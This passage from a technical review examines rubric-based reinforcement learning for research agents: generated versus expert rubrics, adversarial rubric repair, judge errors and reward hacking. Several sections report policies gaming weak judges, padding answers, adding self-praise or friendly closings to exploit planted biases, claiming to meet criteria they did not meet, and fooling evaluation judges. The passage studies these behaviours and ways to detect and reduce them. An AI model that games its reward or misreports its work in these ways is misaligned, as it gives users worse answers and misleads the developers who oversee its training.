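Between steps 200 and 600, the share of well-formed rubrics rose from 70% to 99%, while the share of tied groups fell from 32% to 27%. That small drop could be due to chance, since a percentage based on 100 groups has a standard error of about five points. The later rise from 29% to 44% is less likely to be due to chance alone. Formatting can't explain most of the ties, because at step 600 only 1% of the rubrics were malformed but 27% of the groups still tied.

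The first three measures don't depend on the reports being graded, so they can improve without making the rewards more informative. The criterion "States that HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations" is well formed, specific and true, but if all the reports in a group give the right number, they all get the same mark. A judge may also give the same round score to reports that differ slightly.

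The rate of tied rewards reveals this problem, but it has to be measured repeatedly throughout training because the answers keep changing. It also doesn't reveal a false criterion, such as the earlier one that required the number 500, because that criterion separated the reports perfectly.

### How far generated rubrics are from expert ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already labeled the better one. The pairs cover chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety tasks, but not deep research. Annotators then wrote short yes-or-no criteria from the request alone, usually four to six per request. Seven judge models each judged which answer was better with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often four of the models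 chose correctly.

| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across all seven models, the gap between the model's own rubric and the human one ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points. Because the judge stayed the same, the difference comes from the criteria. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, since Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This selection also helps explain why some judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric.

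Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many rubrics it sampled for each request, but it reached 75.4% with two human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

Some generated rubrics didn't account for flaws in the request. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. A research question can also be flawed, for example if it asks why a law reduced injuries when the evidence doesn't show that it did.

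Models also wrote criteria that the request didn't need more often than people did. When Zhang and colleagues scored each criterion for necessity, 17.9% of the model-written ones got the lowest score, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. Writing criteria for each case can still be better than using one general list. In *CriticGen* (2026), people rated rubrics for 240 question-and-answer pairs on a five-point scale. Relevance averaged 3.33 for a fixed rubric and 3.97 for rubrics written for each pair. Coverage rose less, from 4.03 to 4.24.

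### What it means to agree with an expert

The simplest way to compare two rubrics is to match their criteria. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, five rubric-writing methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. They call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but such criteria aren't necessarily false and may cover something useful that the annotators left out.

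Matching scores also depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HealthBench's expert rubrics and found that the score fell from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other. Counting shared words avoids having to decide what counts as a match, but it rewards similar phrasing. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested rubric generators on medical questions and the deep-research prompts of ResearchRubrics. A generator fine-tuned on examples did well on word overlap, but generators that first retrieved examples similar to the current question came closest to the expert rubrics in the paper's own similarity scores.

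For factual research, a criterion on the right subject is of limited use if it doesn't specify the answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) shows this on three benchmarks for financial research agents. On all three, a method called Qworld covered more of the experts' subjects than FinAutoRubric did, but the rankings its rubrics produced for the same eight answers to a question agreed least with the experts'. FinAutoRubric more often included the expected value, such as a particular growth rate, doing so for 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the expert criteria on the three benchmarks. Its rankings agreed best with the experts' on two benchmarks and about as well as the top method's on the third.

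Comparing the rankings that two rubrics produce shows whether they have the same effect, even if their wording differs. The result depends on which answers are ranked. Two rubrics may both rank an excellent answer above a terrible one but order eight good answers from the same policy differently, and GRPO depends on comparing answers from the same policy.

Skalnes and colleagues tried a more direct test, in which a model edits an answer to satisfy one rubric and a judge scores the result on the other. Suppose an answer meets two of an expert's five criteria and fails the other three. The model makes the smallest changes that let the answer meet every generated criterion. If the edited answer still meets the original two expert criteria and now meets one of the three it had failed, the transfer is one-third. In the reverse test, the model edits the answer to fail every generated criterion,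 and the transfer is the share of the expert criteria it had met that it now fails.

The test used 105 HealthBench questions, with answers from GPT-5.6-Terra. Answers edited to fail the generated rubrics no longer met 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before. Answers edited to satisfy the generated rubrics improved little. When Opus-5 wrote the rubrics, the edited answers met 11% of the expert criteria they had previously missed. When either of two smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote them, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer could use such rubrics to detect when a strong model gets worse, but training that model to satisfy them might not bring it much closer to what physicians want.

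A weaker policy may gain more from generated rubrics, since GPT-5.6-Terra's answers probably already met most of the expert criteria that are easy to predict. Gunjal and colleagues trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on generated medical rubrics, and its HealthBench score was close to the one it got when trained on rubrics written by physicians.

Expert rubrics have faults too, which limits how much agreement with them can show about a generated rubric. In the same HealthBench experiment, the physicians' rubrics were more redundant than any of the generated ones. When an edit made an answer fail a physician criterion it had previously met, the result on at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed 53% of the time. *Rubricon* uses four datasets for its comparisons, chosen from many after a read through their expert rubrics.

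### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also test a rubric by trying to write a bad answer that gets full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this test and uses the results to repair the rubric before training. In a simple example from the paper, a rubric that checks only the name of France's capital gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia.

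Their method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy the rubric but contains a specific defect.
2. A judge marks the answer on every criterion. The attack fails if the answer misses any of them.
3. A second judge checks that the defect is really there and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to detect the defect.
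5. The first judge marks the answer again. The software accepts the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are still intact.

The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. The attacker and the repair model both have access to a record of earlier attacks and accepted revisions, which helps keep a new repair from undoing an old one.

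Yang and colleagues measured how often the finished rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score, on nine test sets covering chat, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and safety. None of the tasks involved search. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the request | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes a possible defect but writes no answer | 71.69% |
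| Attacker writes an answer without a deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
| RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The second and third rows show that most of the gain depends on having a concrete bad answer. When the attacker only described a defect, the repair model could not confirm that the defect would get past the rubric, and some repairs may have penalized good answers. On one group of test sets, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 while accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, so the improvement did not come simply from adding criteria. Models that already wrote good rubrics benefited less. On the same test sets, GLM-5.1 improved only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

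Yang and colleagues also trained three small models with the rubrics, again without search. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but it led by less than one point in eight of those.

The acceptance test requires only that the revised rubric catch the answer that exposed the gap. A new criterion about the location of Paris will pass this test, but it won't catch a false statement about the city's population. Seven rounds of attacks can't cover every false aside a long report might contain, and a policy trained for thousands of steps may find gaps the attacker missed.

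The judges' work would also be harder with research reports. An attacker could satisfy the earlier criterion on the size of the change in head injuries by inventing a study with a plausible figure. The second judge would need to search to find out that the study doesn't exist, and the repair model would need to search for the correct figure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the second judge can end up in the rubric. If that judge mistakes a correct but surprising finding for a defect, the repaired rubric will penalize every report that includes it.

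## Detecting an agent that games its rubric

A policy's training reward can rise without its reports improving, because the judge may make mistakes or the rubric may leave something out. Two hypothetical reports on helmet laws show the difference between these two problems.

Suppose a criterion requires a report to state how much head injuries changed after a law and which years it compares. One report says only that head injuries fell by a fifth, and the judge wrongly marks the criterion as met. Another report describes a Danish trial that never took place, but it meets every criterion. The judge correctly gives it full marks, because the rubric is incomplete and has no criterion on invented studies. A more accurate judge would mark the first report down for omitting the years, but would still give the second full marks.

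Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions without search, using fixed rubrics from RubricHub, a collection by Li and colleagues. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training. Judged by the panel's majority vote, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria on answers from the untrained model. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

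### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E=\frac{W_{\text{rejected}}}{W_{\text{new}}}$$

Here *W*<sub>new</sub> is the total weight of the criteria that the training judge newly credits at a checkpoint, across all questions, and *W*<sub>rejected</sub> is the weight of those the whole panel rejects. If the judge newly credits 50 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 20 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate probably understates the problem, because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it.

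| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge, the medical rate for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can also rise when the judge makes no more mistakes than before. If the judge later credits only 30 new criteria and again credits 20 of them wrongly, the rate goes from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the scores. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

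Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, showed a similar decline. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each subject, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. It was only about five points behind on these ordinary answers, which came from older GPT-4 models. The gap became large during training, presumably because GRPO reinforces whichever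 answers the judge overrates.

### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. They used GPT-5.4 to describe why each one happened and a smaller model to sort the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Judge error | Share | Example from a report on helmet laws |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the size of the change and the years compared. The report gives only the size. |
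| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the report to say that fewer people cycled. The report says the law was unpopular. |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about head injuries. The report gives a figure for all cycling injuries. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed between subjects or during training.

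The most common error, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that had only one of two required elements. This matters for DR Tulu, whose persistent criteria often combine several requirements, although its judge can give half marks. Splitting the requirements into separate criteria would help but is hard to do consistently. RubricHub's generator had instructions to test one thing per criterion, but its rubrics still produced these errors.

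*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 medical answers to remove everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but probably not enough to explain why the judges still credited so many criteria after it was deleted.

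In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer contains only a statement that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A better judge didn't solve the second problem, an incomplete rubric. On 500 questions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical model's answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

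Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and it contained more false claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to make more claims and more false ones. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims.

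The rubrics gave the policy an incentive to say more. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to criteria that rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind of criterion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

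Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so this imbalance is probably common. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with a more balanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

The comparison also depends partly on what the panel was looking for. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many users would agree, but someone who wants exhaustive coverage might prefer the trained model. The result was weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were shorter and its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

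*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) found that the total rubric reward on chat, science and medical tasks could rise while particular kinds of quality steadily declined. Developers can look for such declines by tracking these qualities separately during training.

### A warning signal without a judge

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how much the policy's answers would change if it could read the rubric.

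At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{mean}\left[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *C* the rubric, *y* an answer written with the rubric in view, and ℓ the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the value without the rubric to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, because the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

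Those answers are a useful target because the model could already meet many criteria when it knew what they were. Before training, it scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when shown the rubric and 0.25 otherwise.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, and ending the run at that point would have avoided most of the later decline in the panel's score. The training judge's score could not have been used to detect this decline, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

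The signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

When the rubric evolves, each revision changes the answers that the policy writes with the rubric in view, so the gap could move even if the policy hadn't changed. A developer would need to measure the gap on a separate set of questions with fixed rubrics. For a research agent, those 3,000 answers would also require real searches and take about as many rollouts as 12 steps of DR Tulu's training.

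### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases, and it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting a known bias. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric and another adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the total. The researchers also track the rubric score alone, so they can see when the total rises but the rubric score does not.

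They trained Qwen3-4B, without search, on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench questions. They considered hacking to have begun once the total had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The table gives the training step at which this happened.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
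| Friendly closing phrases | No hacking | 68 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |

The policy tended to exploit a bias toward a feature sooner if that feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two frequencies over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio. For example, if 40 of 100 good answers and 25 of 100 bad answers have a feature, the odds are 40/60 and 25/75, and the ratio is 2. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, at 0.53 and 0.57, and took longest to appear. Friendly closings on HealthBench had a ratio of 1.02 and appeared first.

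This pattern is tentative because each task had only three hacked runs. If it also holds for research reports, a judge's preference for long reports or many citations might be among the first biases a policy exploits, because good reports tend to be long and cite many sources.

Hacking the rubric could seriously hurt performance. The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. General benchmarks didn't always show the problem. The policy that learned friendly closings scored 43.2 on HealthBench, 4.2 points below the policy trained without the bonus, but the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark (10.7 and 10.6).

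Similar behavior can appear without a planted bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model trained with rubrics. The model increasingly claimed to satisfy them in answers that lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the judge could give such answers high scores. One response is to make the judge quote the text that meets each content criterion and then check the quotation.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It can read the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, suggests a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began. Across the six hacked runs, the best version's estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed steps missed the hacking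 in three of those runs. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer, so the habit is much easier to see by comparing answers over time. The test included only hacked runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric each time.

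They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science questions, without search, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA and scored its answers with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8B medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

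Rubric Dropout removes about 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. It uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a group, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO largely cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. What dropout adds is noise. Before that division, the variance it adds to an answer's lead is

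$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *f* is the share of criteria dropped and δ is how far the answer's mark on a criterion lies from the group's average. Suppose *f* is 0.5, one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.25 on each of four. Under dropout, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. The noise may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, since their experiments don't establish why dropout works.

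The table shows the average score from Claude between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and task | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would do nearly as well without dropout. Identifying the peak requires a stronger judge or another warning signal.

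Most of the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped, and the second run scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science gains of five to seven points are more convincing, though each comes from a single run.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria describe the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain is doubtful, because ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs with the same settings.

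They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ most. Its medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited more criteria, possibly because answers differ most on a criterion while the policy is learning to exploit it. DR Tulu's method, RLER, uses a similar measure to choose which evolving criteria to keep, so it may have the same problem. However, this result comes from one run with a modified version of the reweighting method.

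### What revising the criteria could fix

Revision could help with an incomplete rubric. If the generator detects the invented Danish trial, it can add a negative criterion against describing nonexistent studies. DR Tulu's one-question experiment used the same approach against stray Python code. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding targeted negative criteria and updating rubrics during training, but they tested neither.

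*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) points out that a negative criterion covers only the faults its writer has thought of. A criterion against invented studies, for example, won't catch a wrong figure from a real one. The attacks that *RubricArmor* (2026) runs before training can find more faults early, but not all. *Recursive Reward Improvement* therefore recommends also checking the whole answer for correctness.

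For a research agent, that check requires evidence, but DR Tulu's judge isn't given the agent's sources and may be unable to verify whether a Danish trial took place. The new criterion could therefore fail even if the generator worded it perfectly. The separate citation reward might catch the problem, since it checks whether the cited text supports each claim.

Judge error is harder to fix by revising the rubric, because the same judge applies the new criteria. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that methods that revise rubrics generally leave the scoring procedure unchanged. RLER's deletion rule could favor criteria that the judge applies badly. Suppose none of eight reports states which years it compares, but the judge credits four of them anyway. An even split gives the highest possible standard deviation, so the software would rank that criterion first.

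Clearer wording can still make judging easier. Fan and Yoon's method revises criteria between stages of training. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the criterion keeps its meaning and the judge's marks agree better with reference judgments on held-out cases. The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. But the method also changes the weights and the scoring, and adds a reward for including relevant facts, so we can't tell from those gains how much the new wording contributed.

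More specific wording can also backfire. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested eleven sets of generated rubrics, and models exploited seven of them at least as often as a generic rubric. One possible reason is that a criterion such as "state the threshold" pushes a model to make a claim the evidence doesn't support.

A limited search of papers up to October 2026 found no study that repeats Mahmoud and colleagues' full set of tests with evolving criteria, with or without search. Fan and Yoon's work comes closest, but their method rewords existing requirements and doesn't add new ones as RLER does. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents changing criteria partly as a defense against reward hacking. But it uses DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and evaluation, so an answer that fools the judge could raise both scores.

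Such a study would need a separate set of fixed criteria to measure the exploitation rate, because a criterion added since the last checkpoint has no earlier score to compare with. It would also need judges that compare the reports without any rubric, and preferably some human readers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, reports that policies trained with reasoning models as judges have learned to fool the stronger judge used to evaluate them as well.

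## Measuring what revision adds over a fixed rubric

Training usually improves a policy over its starting model, whether the rubric is revised or fixed. To measure what revision adds, a developer has to train the policy twice from the same checkpoint, with the same questions, judge, search tools, auxiliary rewards and number of steps. One run adds and drops criteria, and the other keeps its first rubric. The developer then tests both policies on new questions, using criteria and judges that weren't part of the training.

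Even this pair of runs does not isolate the effect of revision, because a revised rubric is also longer and its generator has seen more evidence. In a third run, the generator could write the same number of extra criteria once, from the starting model's reports, and keep them fixed. If that run did as well as the revised one, the benefit would come from having a fuller rubric, not from revising it as the policy changes. Shao and colleagues did the first two runs for DR Tulu but not the third.

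### Why training reward is a poor measure

The training reward can't show whether revision improves on a fixed rubric, because revision changes the scale. The earlier report on helmet laws earned 4 of 6 points, or 0.67. If the generator adds a criterion of weight 2 that the report fails, the same report earns 4 of 8 points, or 0.5. A run with revision can therefore show a lower reward than a run with a fixed rubric, even though its reports are better.

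Shao and colleagues found that, even among models trained with the same method, the one with the highest training reward was not always the best on benchmarks. In the clearest case, they skipped supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example transcripts, and started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B. That run reached a higher training reward than the run from the fine-tuned model, but it did much worse on the benchmarks and made many more tool calls.

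They suggest several causes without testing them. The benchmarks' rubrics may reward things that the training rubrics rarely mention. The policy may also have learned preferences specific to its training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Finally, if a weak model writes eight poor reports on a question, the judge may separate them by some superficial feature, which GRPO then reinforces. Among runs that started from the same model, however, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

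Three of DR Tulu's four benchmarks use a different judge from the one in training. SQAv2 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepResearchBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 also wrote the training criteria. ResearchQA uses the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, so an improvement there could partly reflect that judge's preferences. All four benchmarks score reports against rubrics. They therefore don't test whether readers without a rubric would prefer the new reports, a test that the policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues failed.

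### Where DR Tulu's improvement came from

Shao and colleagues report scores for each stage of training.

| Stage | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
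| Final model | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

The published average for the fine-tuned model looks slightly low, since its four scores average 54.5. With either average, fine-tuning accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement and reinforcement learning for about one-third. Fine-tuning also used far less compute, 136 GPU-hours compared with about 27,000 for reinforcement learning. It used about 16,000 transcripts, many written by GPT-5, and as little as 5% of the data brought substantial gains on long reports.

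Fine-tuning taught the model, among other things, how to work as an agent. The untrained model averaged 36.5 when it was given ten search snippets with the question, but only 31.9 when it ran its own searches.

Reinforcement learning added 16.0 points on SQAv2, 14.7 on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchQA and 6.4 on DeepResearchBench. The SQAv2 score is the average of four parts, and the two that measure citations account for about 70% of the increase. Better citation also produced most of the SQAv2 gain in the first 1,000 steps.

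Scores on the other benchmarks rose mostly after step 1,000. By that step, the HealthBench score had risen by 4.1 of its eventual 14.7 points and the DeepResearchBench score by 1.1 of its 6.4. A comparison of rubrics that stopped there would have missed most of the improvement outside SQAv2.

### Turning revision off

To measure the effect of revision, Shao and colleagues compared RLER with a run that kept only the initial search-based rubrics. They trained for 2,500 steps and averaged scores on SQAv2, HealthBench and DeepResearchBench. The run with fixed rubrics fell up to 2 points behind, and the gap widened as training went on. They show the result as a curve and don't give the scores.

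On the same three benchmarks, reinforcement learning had added about 6 points by step 1,000 of the main run and about 12 by the end. If the comparison runs progressed at a similar rate, revision would account for between a sixth and a third of the gain by step 2,500, and the initial rubrics and auxiliary rewards would account for the rest. Revision's gain of about two points is also close to the difference between a general rubric and search-based rubrics in the earlier comparison of starting rubrics.

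The gap is probably more than noise. When Shao and colleagues evaluated the final agent again in a test of browser tools, its HealthBench score rose from 52.8 to 54.0 and its SQAv2 score fell from 88.3 to 87.2, but its average over the three benchmarks did not change. Two other runs that differed only in the citation reward ended about half a point apart on that average. The 2-point gap is larger than either of these differences in the average, and it grew during training.

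However, these checks don't show how far two full runs would differ by chance, and "up to 2 points" is the widest gap on the curve. Repeating the experiment would take a lot of compute. At the main run's rate, 2,500 steps take about 17,000 GPU-hours, so three runs with revision and three without would take about 100,000.

Live search makes a fair comparison harder still. When Shao and colleagues sent the same queries to Google a week apart, the two lists shared only six of ten results on average. Their main run also ran out of search credits several times, and the reward dropped until they bought more. If only one of the two runs being compared lost search access, the drop could look like an effect of revision. The main run kept improving despite these failures, which suggests that an outage would not ruin the comparison.

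### Checking other explanations for the gains

Earlier experiments had found that reinforcement learning can change some Qwen models' scores even when the rewards carry no information, so Shao and colleagues trained a version with random rewards. Both rubric runs beat it on the three-benchmark average, so the judge's marks mattered. This comparison supports training on rubrics in general but doesn't test whether revising them helps.

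The earlier comparison of runs with and without the citation reward is a second control. The runs split at step 650, and by step 1,300 the one with the reward averaged 60.6 and the one without it averaged 61.2. The reward was therefore not driving the gains at that stage. But both runs had already trained with it for 650 steps, so the comparison doesn't measure what it contributed while the agent was first learning to cite. The reward may also have affected the final scores, because the main run used it again near the end.

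The third control, the run with Qwen3-8B as both generator and judge, tests whether the agent was simply learning from stronger models. This run averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, close to the 59.6 of the run with the GPT models, but its results on individual benchmarks were less impressive.

| Gain over the fine-tuned model after 1,000 steps | GPT models | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SQAv2 | +13.5 | +13.0 |
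| HealthBench | +4.1 | +1.6 |
| ResearchQA | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | +1.1 | +0.1 |

With Qwen3-8B, more than four-fifths of the total gain came from SQAv2. The run shows that a small judge and generator can teach most of what raises SQAv2 scores. The evidence is much weaker for the other benchmarks, though the GPT version had hardly improved on two of them by that point in training either.

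The Qwen run still involved stronger models. The policy had already imitated GPT-5's transcripts, and Shao and colleagues describe replacing the judge and the generator of evolving criteria, so the persistent criteria probably still came from a GPT model. There was also no matching Qwen run with revision turned off, so the gain reflects the whole procedure.

### How DR Tulu compared with OpenAI's product

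DR Tulu's average was slightly higher than the one Shao and colleagues give for OpenAI Deep Research. The comparison is with 2025 products.

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

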